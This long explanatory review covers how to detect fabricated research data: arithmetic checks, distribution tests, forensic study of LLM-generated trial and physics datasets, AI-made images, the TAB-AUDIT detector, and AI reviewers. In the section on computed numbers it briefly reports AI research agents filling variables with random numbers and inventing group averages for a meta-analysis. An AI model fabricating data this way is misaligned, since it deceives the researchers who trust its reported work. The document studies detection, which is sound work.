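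As the title of Carlisle's paper acknowledges, a table can look strange for reasons other than fabrication. Authors commonly print the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, and label it the standard deviation. In a group of 100 the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so ordinary differences between groups look ten times too large. Trial designers may also deliberately balance the groups for age or sex, which makes them more alike than chance would. Rows such as weight and body mass index are correlated, so five rows that are alike across groups may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. An editorial that accompanied the study likewise concluded that a flagged trial was either improperly conducted or inaccurately reported.

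The journal *Anaesthesia* nevertheless assessed the baseline tables of every randomised trial that passed its first editorial sift from March 2019 to March 2020, looking for groups that were too similar or too different (Bramley, 2024, *Risk of bias and problematic trials*). Carlisle later audited raw patient records.

### Spread and digits

People who invent results also tend to make the standard deviations too alike. The standard deviations of small groups should vary noticeably from one group to the next. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, gives an example from Dirk Smeesters, the social psychologist who admitted to dropping data. Three groups of 15 people had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. With 15 people, the typical error in a standard deviation of 25 is about 4.6, so three genuine groups should have differed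 by several points. When the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn simulated the study 100,000 times, the standard deviations agreed this closely only 1.21% of the time. For a whole table of Smeesters's results, the figure was 0.021%.

Digit tests check whether digits appear as often as expected in reported numbers. In many natural collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, first digits roughly follow Benford's law. Under this law, the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Made-up numbers may not fit that pattern. The last digits of precise measurements should be spread evenly from 0 to 9, but people who invent them may favour some digits.

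Benford's law applies only to numbers that span several orders of magnitude. Adult heights in centimetres nearly all start with 1, and ratings from 1 to 7 never start with 8 or 9. Crone and Green report that the test needs at least 250 observations to work well, and that studies in medicine, economics, accounting and biology have used it successfully to separate retracted papers from genuine ones. But Anikin (2025), in *Can I trust this paper?*, warns that the method produces many false alarms. Anikin also points out that data generated by an algorithm with realistic distributions will show no obvious digit preferences.

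### Trials against known fakes

Most of these methods became known through cases where someone was already suspicious. Hartgerink and colleagues tested them on a mix of fabricated and genuine results. They invited 1,000 psychologists to fabricate the results of four small studies, and 39 did, for a $30 gift card and the chance of another $50 if their results were among the three hardest to detect. The studies concerned anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, and used questions such as the height of Mount Everest. The psychologists typed means and standard deviations into a spreadsheet, which immediately calculated the test results. The genuine results came from 36 laboratories that had run the same studies.

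Checking for p-values that were too high, a method similar to Carlisle's, did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 on one set of results and 0.52 on another. The psychologists could see these p-values as they typed, which may explain why the values looked normal. Hartgerink thinks the method could still work on patterns that a fabricator does not see while inventing the data, as happened in the Stapel case.

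The researchers' preplanned check on standard deviations failed. One version flagged none of the fakes, and another flagged all 39 fakes and all 36 genuine sets. The check assumed that guesses about miles, births and mountain heights should all vary by the same amount. When the researchers compared only similar quantities, the AUROC rose to between 0.76 and 0.83, and at a strict threshold the check caught 9 of the 39 fakes with no false alarms. Looking for effects that were too large did about as well, with an AUROC of around 0.74. The median fabricated effect was a correlation of 0.89, against 0.66 in the real studies.

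An editor would need to be careful with that "no false alarms" result, because none out of 36 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 8%. If 2% of submissions were fabricated and the check caught 23% of them, as it did here, about a third of its flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about one in 18 at 8%. The researchers also devised the successful version after seeing the first one fail on the same data, so these results probably overstate how well it works.

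In a second experiment, 28 researchers fabricated raw data for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring what it spells. Digit tests did no better than chance at telling fabricated data from genuine data. Checks on spread, effect size and the correlations between variables ranged from fairly good to excellent. The 2019 paper on both experiments, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, argues against applying the tools widely or automatically, and recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

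Hartgerink's studies could not use GRIM because it did not suit the measurements. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, tested it on 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data and 366 similar articles. Of the means that Crone could test, 98.0% in the retracted articles and 98.5% in the others passed GRIM. GRIMMER did no better. Statcheck found gross errors in 17.6% of the retracted articles it could read and 25.1% of the comparison articles. Statcheck could read results in only 34 retracted articles, so the gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fraudulent papers contain more of these errors.

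Crone had to guess many group sizes by dividing the total number of participants evenly, and worried that wrong guesses had hidden some errors. That seems unlikely to explain the result, because a wrong group size tends to make correct means fail, not wrong ones pass. Effect sizes were again the best indicator. The median difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted articles and 0.57 in the rest. Of the 36 retracted articles with enough data, 19 had effects significantly larger than those in their comparison articles. Crone did not run the same test on honest articles individually, so its false positive rate is unknown, and it would also flag a researcher who had found a real, large effect.

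### Why computed numbers pass

Crone's results make sense if most of the fabricators invented or altered a dataset and let software do the sums. Statistics calculated this way pass the arithmetic checks automatically, even if the data are invented. Whole-number ratings add up to a whole number, so their mean is a possible one and passes GRIM. Their squares also add up to a whole number, so the standard deviation passes GRIMMER. SPRITE looks for a dataset with the reported mean and standard deviation, and the invented dataset is one. Statcheck compares a p-value with its test statistic, and the two match because the software calculated both.

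In papers of this kind, arithmetic checks find only copying mistakes and misprinted sample sizes, which honest authors also make. The checks flag fabricated papers no more often than genuine ones, so a flag is not evidence of fabrication.

The distribution checks are different, because an invented dataset can have unlikely properties and pass every calculation.

| Check | What it needs | What happens if the numbers come from an invented dataset |
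|---|---|---|
| GRIM | Mean of whole-number scores; groups below about 100 | Passes, apart from reporting errors |
| GRIMMER | The same, plus the standard deviation | Passes, apart from reporting errors |
| SPRITE | Mean, standard deviation and limits of the scale | A matching dataset always exists, though it may look odd |
| Statcheck | Test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value | Passes, apart from reporting errors |
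| Carlisle's test | Baseline means, standard deviations and group sizes | Fails if the groups are too alike or too different |
| Spread of standard deviations | Several comparable groups | Fails if the groups vary too little |
| Digit tests | Many precise numbers | Can fail if a person made up the digits; usually passes if a computer did |
| Effect size | Similar studies to compare with | Fails if the effect is implausibly large |

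Anikin mentions two faults that can remain even in computer-generated data: randomised groups that match too well, and a lack of the complex correlations found in real measurements. Most of the evidence on these faults comes from data fabricated by people, and researchers have only recently begun to test the checks on AI-generated datasets.

A chatbot that writes a results table as text makes up numbers much as a careless fraudster would, and nothing ensures that its means are possible for its sample sizes. An AI research agent usually runs code. When the agents in the Earth sciences filled their variables with random numbers after a failed download, any average their code then calculated was a correct average of random numbers. The group averages that the agent made up for a meta-analysis might have failed a GRIM test, but the pooled result followed correctly from them. If fabrication moves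 from chatbots that write tables to agents that run analyses, arithmetic checks will catch a smaller share of it, however well journals apply them.

### How many fabricators are careless

There is some evidence that many people who fabricate results don't go to the trouble of inventing a dataset. Hartgerink's psychologists knew that statisticians would examine their fabricated numbers and that they could win money for fooling them, yet 28 of the 39 said they had not used a random number generator. The exaggerated effects of those 28 were easier to spot, with an average AUROC of 0.80, against 0.60 for the 11 who had used one. Hartgerink did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, because the groups were so small.

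Crone's retracted articles, however, passed GRIM even though their authors could hardly have been trying to get past it. Most of the articles appeared between 2005 and 2015, and Brown and Heathers did not publish the test until 2016. Crone suggests that fraudsters may report results unusually carefully or choose the p-values they want in advance. But many of the retracted articles were in Stapel's field, and Stapel invented or altered whole datasets, so the calculations would have been correct without any special care. The sample may not represent fabricators in general, since it is small, comes mostly from social psychology and includes only those who were caught.

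The checks' usefulness depends heavily on the share of fabricators who type their numbers in. Suppose an arithmetical check catches 80% of typed fakes and flags 5% of all other papers, honest or fabricated. It would catch 42.5% of fakes if half of fabricators type their numbers, but 12.5% if a tenth do. If 2% of submissions are fabricated, about one in seven flagged papers would be fabricated in the first case and one in twenty in the second. Since the check costs almost nothing to run, a journal might still want it, if only to get honest mistakes corrected before publication.

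To measure the share of fabricated papers that pass these checks, a journal would have to check a random sample of submissions and then request the raw data for all of them, including those that passed. Brown and Heathers requested data only for papers that failed, so their study cannot show how many fabricated papers passed. A journal that examines both the baseline tables and the patient records of the same trials, as *Anaesthesia* has done for some of its submissions, is well placed to compare the two. University investigators could help by recording how a fabricator produced the numbers, because the method determines whether these checks could have caught them. For AI research agents, this record often already exists, since the logs show whether the agent ran a calculation or simply wrote down a figure.

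## How checks perform on raw data and images made by AI

If a paper's arithmetic is sound, an investigator has to examine the data behind it. Since 2023, several teams have had language models make datasets or scientific images, then examined the results themselves or asked other people to. These experiments give some idea of which checks still catch some fabrications, but they are small, and few measured how often the same checks would flag honest work.

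### Invented eye-surgery trials

In November 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published an experiment in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in which they used GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical trial. The fake trial covered 300 eyes of 250 patients with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. It compared transplants that replace the full thickness of the cornea with transplants that leave the innermost layer in place, and the fabricated data made the full-thickness operation look worse. A real trial with 77 participants had found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

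*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to look for signs of fabrication. Hanson reports in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that they found patients whose names did not match their sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no link between vision before and after surgery. Measurements on the same patient are usually related, but a program that fills each column separately can get every average right without reproducing those relationships.

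Matthias Wjst, who later joined Taloni's team, obtained the file and ran his own checks. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* lists seven flaws he found with a short script. No values were missing, which he considers impossible in a real trial. Many patients were 17 years old, surgeons had performed non-urgent operations at weekends, and the vision scores took only five different values. But he disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu about the correlation, because he did not expect vision before the operation to predict vision afterwards very well. His view is at least plausible, since the surgeon replaces much of the tissue that caused the poor vision. Records from real transplant patients would show who was right, but Wjst had none.

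Wilkinson was not very worried. He told Hanson that he had been asking people for GPT-made datasets and that every one so far had been "pretty poor". He also thought most fabricators have little statistical skill and would not know what to ask a chatbot for. Taloni, however, expected a real fabricator to keep correcting the file until the problems were gone.

*Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 12 datasets that GPT-4o made in November 2024 for three fictional trials of eye treatments. Taloni's team ran 304 tests and found 103 marks of fabrication (33.9%). They used what they had learned to build a customised version of the chatbot, had it make 12 more datasets and repeated the tests. This time they found 14 marks in 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the new datasets passed as authentic.

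Some of the tests look for contradictions, such as a recorded age that does not fit the patient's other details. Others are statistical and check whether last digits are spread evenly, whether a variable has a believable distribution with a few extreme values, and whether related variables rise and fall together. In the first batch, the team found 12 cases of near-zero correlation between study variables, 7 of repetitive last digits and 6 of suspicious distributions. They also found 12 mismatches between names and sex, 12 cases of first visits at weekends and 9 of wrongly calculated ages.

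The contradictions are the easiest marks to explain to an editor, but journals would often be unable to look for them. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* that hospitals commonly remove or obscure dates of birth and operation dates before sharing records, to protect patients' privacy. Hospitals normally remove names too. Checks on names, weekend visits and ages produced 33 of the 103 marks in the first batch, so about a third of the evidence might be missing from the file a journal receives.

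The 4.6% is hard to interpret because the study compared two batches of fakes with each other, not with genuine trials. If each test had a 5% chance of failing on honest data, a common threshold, honest datasets would fail about 15 of 304 tests, and the second batch failed 14. Some tests, such as the one on names, should almost never fail on honest data, so the fakes were probably somewhat worse than this comparison makes them look.

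An editor would also need to decide how many failed tests are enough to flag a dataset. The team ran about 25 tests on each dataset. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, an editor who flagged every dataset with at least one failure would flag about 72% of honest ones. A stricter rule would still have easily caught the first batch, whose datasets averaged between eight and nine failures each. Datasets in the second batch averaged just over one.

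Four of the 12 datasets passed, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The second batch was also checked with the same tests whose results had guided its construction. Someone fabricating data for a journal may not know which tests an investigator will run, and the study does not show how the four datasets that passed would have done on different tests.

### Matching averages and losing relationships

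Barr and colleagues wanted to create artificial patient records that students and programmers could use without privacy problems, not to commit fraud. They modelled the records on a real database of surgical patients in Seoul so they could compare the two. When GPT-4o received only a description of the 13 variables, it produced 6,166 patients, of whom half had diabetes and half needed a blood transfusion, compared with 10% and 5% in the real database. The average patient weighed 97 kg instead of 62. A surgeon would spot these errors immediately. When the team supplied summary statistics from the real database, 12 of the 13 variables no longer differed significantly from the real ones.

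The exception was body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The published confidence intervals imply that its standard deviation was about 5.2 among the artificial patients and 3.6 among the real ones. Tall people usually weigh more than short people, which keeps the index within a fairly narrow range. If a program picks heights and weights separately, some short patients get a tall person's weight and the index varies more. For this dataset, separate picking would give a standard deviation of about 5.0, close to what GPT-4o produced. Barr and colleagues did not test relationships between variables, but the artificial data seem to lack the usual one between height and weight, and a reader could have worked that out from the summary table.

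*Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a newer replication. In September 2026 the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash summary statistics for 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures, and each model made 1,000 records. The team withheld the correlations but asked for clinically plausible relationships between variables. Gemini matched the averages almost exactly, Claude came close and GPT did less well.

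All three models had trouble with the relationships between variables. Across 36 pairs, the correlations were off by 0.09 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model, and the worst was off by 0.71. Two random samples of 1,000 genuine patients from the same population would differ by about 0.035 on average, so the models' errors were roughly three times what chance would produce. Some records were also medically odd. In Claude's dataset, 24 patients had received more rehabilitation than their hospital stay allowed, even under a generous limit. GPT gave 44 patients a combination of fracture and operation that did not occur in the real sample.

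An editor would not have the real records to compare with. Published studies of hip fractures could show roughly what the correlations ought to be, but hospitals differ, so a correlation that is 0.1 too low is not enough to accuse an author. An error of 0.71 would be much stronger grounds for suspicion. Each model made only one dataset, so the differences between models may not mean much. Stronger models were also available at the time.

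### Data that have to obey physics

In the physical sciences, an investigator can also compare data with known physical laws and the instrument's usual behaviour. The quantum-device experiments by Frolov and Kravchenko show how far fake data can satisfy such checks. They used ChatGPT's data-analysis tool, mainly in a version that ran on GPT-5.4, to synthesise four sets of measurements on a transmon, a superconducting circuit used in quantum computers. A referee who compared the four plots would have found no contradiction in the device's properties. The plots also contained the sudden jumps that stray electric charges cause in real devices. However, Frolov and Kravchenko noticed that ChatGPT may leave out some finer physics, such as transitions to higher energy levels, and they suggest checking for such omissions as signs of synthesis.

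They also altered genuine data by having ChatGPT add a peak at zero voltage to an unremarkable measurement on a nanowire. Physicists might read such a peak as a sign of Majorana modes, quantum states that they have sought for years. The change affected a strip only a few pixels wide. Almost everything else in the file was real, including the noise, so there is very little for a test of the whole file to detect. But a fabricator who keeps measuring the same wire has to make larger and larger changes to keep the new data consistent with the false peak.

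In a third experiment, ChatGPT produced artificial noise with the same frequency spectrum as a recording from a lock-in amplifier, an instrument that physicists use to measure weak signals. This noise would therefore pass a check of the spectrum alone. An investigator could still examine the number of digits, the rounding, or differences in noise between columns that the instrument records together.

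Frolov and Kravchenko judged the plausibility of these data themselves and did not ask other physicists to pick out the fakes. Their main evidence that fakes can still be detected is that ChatGPT lost consistency over long measurement series. It also could not reliably return to an earlier version of a dataset after a change went wrong.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had much less success getting realistic data. They asked GPT-5.2 to write programs that simulate a short circuit with protective diodes, and compared the output with a recording from their earlier experiment. Given only the circuit's basic settings, the model produced a current of 50 amperes, while the real circuit carried 8.5. After they described the full procedure, it produced a voltage of 0.05 volts, while the real one was 0.91. The voltage also fell as the current rose, which does not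 happen in an ordinary resistor.

The simulated noise was also wrong. Real sensors respond slowly, so each reading resembles the one before. The correlation between successive voltage readings was 0.47 in the real recording and 0.05 in the model's first attempt. Real noise was stronger at low frequencies, while the simulated noise had unexplained peaks at high frequencies or was spread too evenly across the spectrum.

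Kimuya and colleagues rely heavily on a test of causal structure, meaning how the numbers were produced. An instrument measures voltage and current separately, each with its own errors. They argue that a recorded resistance should therefore never exactly equal voltage divided by current. The typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the real data and zero, to the limit of the computer's precision, in the model's data.

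An exact match between resistance and voltage divided by current is much weaker evidence of fabrication than Kimuya and colleagues suggest. Laboratories often calculate resistance from voltage and current instead of measuring it, so the match is exact in honest data too. Kimuya and colleagues describe the resistance in their own experiment as calculated. Their real recording shows the same perfect agreement in its power column, which equals voltage times current. An exact match shows that somebody calculated a column, which is suspicious only if the researchers claim to have measured it.

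Their comparison with a physical law has a similar problem. They fitted an equation for the circuit to each dataset, and the model's data fitted badly. But R², which measures how well an equation accounts for variation, was negative for the real data, meaning the equation predicted the voltage slightly worse than a simple average would have. The errors were small in absolute terms because the real voltage hardly varied. Still, an investigator who relied on R² would have rejected the genuine recording.

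Kimuya and colleagues conclude that current types of language models cannot produce valid data for experiments unlike those in their training data, regardless of the prompt. Their test of one circuit and one model is not enough to support that. They also date their version of GPT-5.2 to March 2024, before OpenAI had released that model, so it is unclear which model they tested.

Their results are still compatible with those of Frolov and Kravchenko. A transmon follows textbook equations that ChatGPT can solve, while few people have described this particular short circuit. That suggests physical checks work best on unusual experiments, but these are also the experiments for which an investigator is least likely to have a genuine recording or a generally accepted law to compare with.

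### Images of things that never existed

Most image checks look for copying or editing. Altering a photograph by hand tends to leave straight edges or repeated regions, and Mike Rossner, a consultant on image integrity, told Chemistry World that AI-generated images lack these marks. The magazine was reporting on a 2025 study of nanomaterials, in which Nadiia Davydiuk, Quinn Besford and colleagues used ChatGPT to make electron-microscope pictures of materials that do not exist.

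The team also surveyed 250 scientists. Each participant saw either a real image or an AI-made version of it and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure", according to the University of Hamburg (2025), where one of the researchers works. The survey used six pairs of images. Experts were right 40% to 51% of the time, which Reeves-McLaren calls indistinguishable from chance. Whether that is correct depends on how the researchers counted "unsure". For example, if 45% of experts were right and 20% were unsure, 56% of those who gave a definite answer would have been right. That would still be too inaccurate for journals to screen manuscripts.

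Radiologists did better with X-rays. *AI-generated medical scans prove nearly indistinguishable from reality* (Çıtak, 2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists judged 264 real and AI-made images, knowing that some were fake, and were right 75% of the time on average. If they were equally good at recognising both kinds, and 2% of the X-rays sent to a journal were fake, about one in 17 of the images they called fake would be fake. A reviewer who does not expect fakes would probably miss more of them.

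Software may pick up patterns that people cannot see, but the only test on the nanomaterials pictures was informal. When Rossner ran the published article through Proofig, it did not catch the AI-made pictures. When Proofig's founder, Kolodkin-Gal, ran it, the program flagged one figure. He said the company sets the program to produce very few false positives, to avoid overwhelming editors or leading them to accuse honest authors, and that some fakes may get through as a result. This is a reasonable choice when most images are genuine, but it means a clean result is not good evidence that an image is real.

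There is less evidence about western blots, the protein images that worry Greenbaum. In 2022, Elisabeth Bik suspected that AI had made the images in more than 600 fabricated studies, probably from a single paper mill, according to Chemistry World's *AI-generated images could make it almost impossible to detect fake papers*. A blot gives an examiner little to check because it is mostly a few dark bands on a pale background.

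### How honest data can fail the same checks

Nearly every mark of fabrication in these experiments can also have an innocent cause.

| What an investigator checks | What looked wrong in AI-made data | How honest data can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Names, ages and dates | Names that did not fit the sex; visits at weekends | Typing errors; weekend clinics; dates shifted for privacy |
| Missing values | None at all | The analyst removed incomplete records |
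| Correlations | Near zero, or far from those in real patients | Small samples; a treatment that resets the outcome |
| Distribution shape and outliers | Too many identical ages; few distinct scores | Age limits for joining the study; scales with few steps |
| Instrument noise | Successive readings unrelated; wrong spectrum | Long gaps between readings; filtering |
| Agreement between columns | Exact | One column calculated from the others |

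The hip-fracture study shows how real data can end up with no missing values for an innocent reason. Of 23,843 eligible hospital records, 11,713 lacked at least one value the researchers needed, which supports Wjst's view that real clinical data have gaps. But the researchers dropped those records before they began, as many analysts do. A journal that received their final file would have seen 1,000 patients with no missing values.

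Honest measurements can also fail checks based on physics. Reeves-McLaren ran an automatic test of chemical plausibility on 840 entries in a database of crystal structures, all with the same simple arrangement as rock salt. Only 50.8% passed. Some failed because the test's parameters were inadequate and others because the sample had contained more than one material. A journal that treated each failure as a sign of fabrication would have questioned about half of the entries.

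Mo and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that algorithms still largely fail to detect synthetic datasets. The experiments only partly support this, since a simple program could find the many errors in the first GPT-4o batch. A bigger obstacle is that journals seldom have the patient records needed to run such a program. Editors who do ask for these records find problems. Mo and colleagues cite an audit of individual participant data from 153 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020, which found false data in 44% of the trials and fabricated data in 26%.

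It is unclear how far these results apply to the manuscripts that journals receive now. The datasets came from eye surgery, general surgery, hip fractures and two areas of physics. Only the fake eye-surgery data went through a full forensic analysis, and they came from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Researchers made all of the fabricated data for these tests and said so. Someone fabricating data for a real submission may take less care than Taloni's team did, or may have a better model.

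### The experiment still to run

A convincing test would mix genuine and fabricated datasets and give them to examiners who don't know which are fake or how many. The genuine ones must come from studies already verified against hospital records or instrument logs, because a check that correctly flagged an undetected fraud among them would be marked wrong. The fakes should come from the strongest current models, with some made by people for comparison. They should include altered copies of real files, since Frolov and Kravchenko's nanowire example suggests that these are the hardest to catch.

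The examiners would have to decide in advance what counts as a flag, because a check revised on the same data used to test it, as Hartgerink's team did, would look more accurate than it is. About 100 fakes would be enough to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. Measuring the false positive rate would take a larger number of genuine datasets. If the examiners flagged none out of 300, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

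Wilkinson and Taloni disagree about how skilled and persistent fabricators are, and the experiment could measure how much this matters. One group of participants would fake data with no training in statistics and only an hour to work, while another would know the standard checks and have unlimited time. If the examiners caught nearly all of the first group's datasets and few of the second's, how well the checks worked for journals would depend on which kind of fabricator is more common.

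Half of the examiners should also receive a genuine dataset from the same kind of patient or instrument. Wjst and Wilkinson could not settle whether vision before a transplant should predict vision afterwards, because neither had real records to consult. If the genuine dataset greatly improved the examiners' accuracy, journals and funders would have a reason to build collections of verified data for the fields where they most often suspect fabrication.

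## Detectors and AI reviewers that judge the finished paper

Journals seldom receive raw data, so a check they can run on every submission has to work from the manuscript alone. Some researchers have trained programs on known fakes to recognise new ones. Others have asked language models to review manuscripts as a human referee would. Both methods are cheap enough to use on thousands of papers, but most of the evidence about them comes from test sets in which about half the papers are fake.

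### How TAB-AUDIT scores a table

Huang and colleagues built their detector, TAB-AUDIT, on the idea that a language model imitates the wording of a results table better than its numbers. To test this, they used perplexity, a measure of how typical a string of words or digits is.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well those probabilities matched the actual text. For a text of *n* tokens it equals exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token *i* based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step.

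TAB-AUDIT makes two versions of each table. One keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the numbers, spelled out digit by digit. A separate language model calculates the perplexity of each version. If *d* is the perplexity of the digits minus the perplexity of the wording, the table's score is sign(*d*) × ln(1 + |*d*|).

If a table's digits have a perplexity of 41 and its wording has a perplexity of 12, the gap is 29 and the score is ln 30, or about 3.4. If the two perplexities were swapped, the score would be −3.4. The logarithm stops a few extreme tables from dominating, since a gap ten times as large would only raise the score to 5.7. A high score means the table has conventional headings and surprising numbers. Because both perplexities come from the same table, an unusual topic should distort the gap less than it distorts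 either one alone.

The full detector also uses the perplexities themselves, the shape of the table and some simple statistics on its numbers. For example, 42% of columns in GPT-4o's tables rose or fell steadily, against 19% in human tables, and the most common value made up 20% of the numbers in GPT-4o's tables, against 11% in human ones. TAB-AUDIT takes the median of each feature across all the tables in a paper, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, turns the medians into one score. Using medians keeps one badly extracted table from distorting the score, but a single invented table in an otherwise genuine paper may also barely change it.

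### Good on the old model, poor on the next

The benchmark contains 1,173 AI-made papers with invented results and 1,215 human papers, all on natural language processing. GPT-4o wrote 976 of the AI-made papers, and the team trained the detector on most of these. GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which the team used only for testing. The detector's AUROC was 0.987 on new GPT-4o papers and 0.883 on the GPT-5.2 papers. Three doctoral students in computer science scored 0.66 when they tried to pick out the AI-made tables among 50. They saw the tables without the papers around them, and a sample of three is too small to show much about reviewers in general.

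The detector's AUROC fell only modestly, to 0.883, but its detection rate fell sharply at a strict threshold. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 5% of human papers. It then caught 182 of the 195 GPT-4o fakes in the test set (93.3%), but only 43 of the 197 GPT-5.2 fakes (21.8%). Editors can use only strict thresholds like this one.

Fabricators can use models released after a detector was trained. The detector can be retrained, but nobody can be sure in advance which version will work on later models. The team also tried a simpler detector with different combinations of training papers and models for calculating perplexity. The combination that did best on GPT-4o papers, with an AUROC of 0.981, did worst on GPT-5.2 papers, with 0.638.

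Tests of separate features suggest why the detector transfers badly. The theory centers on the gap in perplexity between digits and wording, but that gap alone had an AUROC of only 0.637 to 0.794 on GPT-4o papers, depending on the model that calculated the perplexities. Either perplexity alone did better. Table shape alone, such as the number of rows and columns, reached 0.963. A small table is not evidence that nobody ran the experiment, so much of the 0.987 probably reflects GPT-4o's layout habits. Statistics on the numbers alone did reach 0.950, which fits the team's broader claim that invented numbers look different. However, the team ran these tests only on GPT-4o's papers, so it is unclear which features still work on GPT-5.2's.

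The false positive rate may not transfer either. The team ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and it flagged 17, or 1.16%. A threshold that flags 5% of honest papers should have flagged about 73. The low figure suggests that the rate depends on the kind of paper, so it could exceed 5% in another field. Nobody has established whether the 17 flagged papers contain invented results.

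### Recognising AI authorship

Every AI-made paper in that benchmark had invented results, and every human paper presumably had real ones. The benchmark therefore can't show whether TAB-AUDIT recognises invented numbers or just the way AI makes tables. An honest researcher who asks a chatbot to lay out real results might also get a high score.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, paired 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on the same problems. They measured how well the parts of each paper connect, for example whether any other section refers to a given table and whether citations come with a comparison. A score combining these measures picked out the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for the best general detector of AI text and 68.5% for the best AI reviewer. But when the threshold was set to flag 5% of human papers, the score caught only 27.2% of the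 AI papers.

Many of those AI papers report experiments that an AI system really ran, so the score measures authorship, not fabrication. Oh and colleagues also revised the AI papers with a method that preserves the reported numbers, and the scores moved close to human levels even though the results had not changed. The score also tends to be worse for human papers that reviewers rated poorly, so false alarms would fall disproportionately on weak but honest papers.

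### AI reviewers and invented papers

An AI reviewer might do better, because it can assess a paper's argument as well as the patterns in its numbers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-5 write papers on AI research without running any experiments. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed them.

To turn the reviewers' scores into accept-or-reject decisions, the team ran the same reviewers on 200 genuine submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and chose a pass mark that would accept about the same share as the conference had, just under 32%. They also used a slightly lower mark, at which a paper had at least an even chance of human acceptance.

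The team made six groups of fakes, each written in a different way. The most successful group had an acceptance rate of 82% at the lower mark and 67% at the higher one. The higher mark allows a fairer comparison, although the 82% has drawn the most attention. The higher mark let through about 32% of genuine submissions and between 32% and 67% of the fakes in each group, so the AI reviewers were at least as lenient with papers that had no experiments behind them as with real ones. No human refereed the fakes, so these figures don't predict what a conference with human reviewers would accept.

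The reviewers did notice problems. In one group of fakes, o3 raised integrity concerns about half of the papers. But these concerns often had little effect on the score. Between 26% and 52% of the fakes that o3 flagged, depending on the group, still scored high enough for acceptance.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in 100 papers, half of them invented and half genuine ICLR submissions. The share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but acceptance also rose, from 28% to 44% at the higher acceptance threshold. The team attribute this to the warnings being barely connected to the scores, and suggest requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted.

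That would also send many genuine papers to senior reviewers. Only 50 of the 100 papers were invented, so if 86 drew a concern, at least 36 of the 50 genuine papers (72%) were among them. The acceptance figures combine both kinds of paper, so part of the increase may have come from genuine papers.

The reviewers also had to label each paper as supported or at risk of fabrication. The most accurate, o3, labelled 67% of the papers correctly. It caught 81.6% of the fakes but also flagged 44.9% of the genuine submissions. GPT-4.1 labelled no papers as at risk, so it was right half the time. When the team dropped the review and asked only for the label, o3 caught 98% of the fakes and flagged 84% of the genuine papers.

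*FARS* (2026), which describes a system that carries out research automatically, also states that current AI reviewers are not designed to detect invented results. The system's developers had human experts review its papers instead, and checked the papers against their source files.

If conferences relied on such reviewers anyway, authors might adapt to them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which authors choose between work aimed at acceptance and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and judging by surface signs. More acceptance-oriented papers increase reviewers' workload, which makes quick judgements more tempting, and quick judgements make acceptance-oriented papers more rewarding for authors. Under some conditions the two habits reinforce each other, and a temporary effort to review carefully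 helps only if it is large enough to push the community past a tipping point. The model's inputs are illustrative, so it shows how this could happen, not that it is happening at any conference.

### What a half-and-half test hides

The table shows how the same detectors would fare if 2% of submissions were fabricated, as in the earlier examples, instead of half.

| Detector and fakes | Fakes caught | Honest papers flagged | Flags that are right if half are fake | Flags that are right if 2% are fake |
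|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB-AUDIT, GPT-4o papers | 93.3% | 5.4% | 95% | 26% |
| TAB-AUDIT, GPT-5.2 papers | 21.8% | 5.4% | 80% | 8% |
| o3, review plus label | 81.6% | 44.9% | 65% | 4% |
| o3, label only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 54% | 2% |

The last row is no better than picking papers at random. Accuracy is just as misleading, because a program that flags nothing would be right half the time on Jiang and colleagues' test set but 98% of the time on real submissions. o3's accuracy would fall from 67% on the test set to about 56% on real submissions, because it would wrongly flag so many honest papers.

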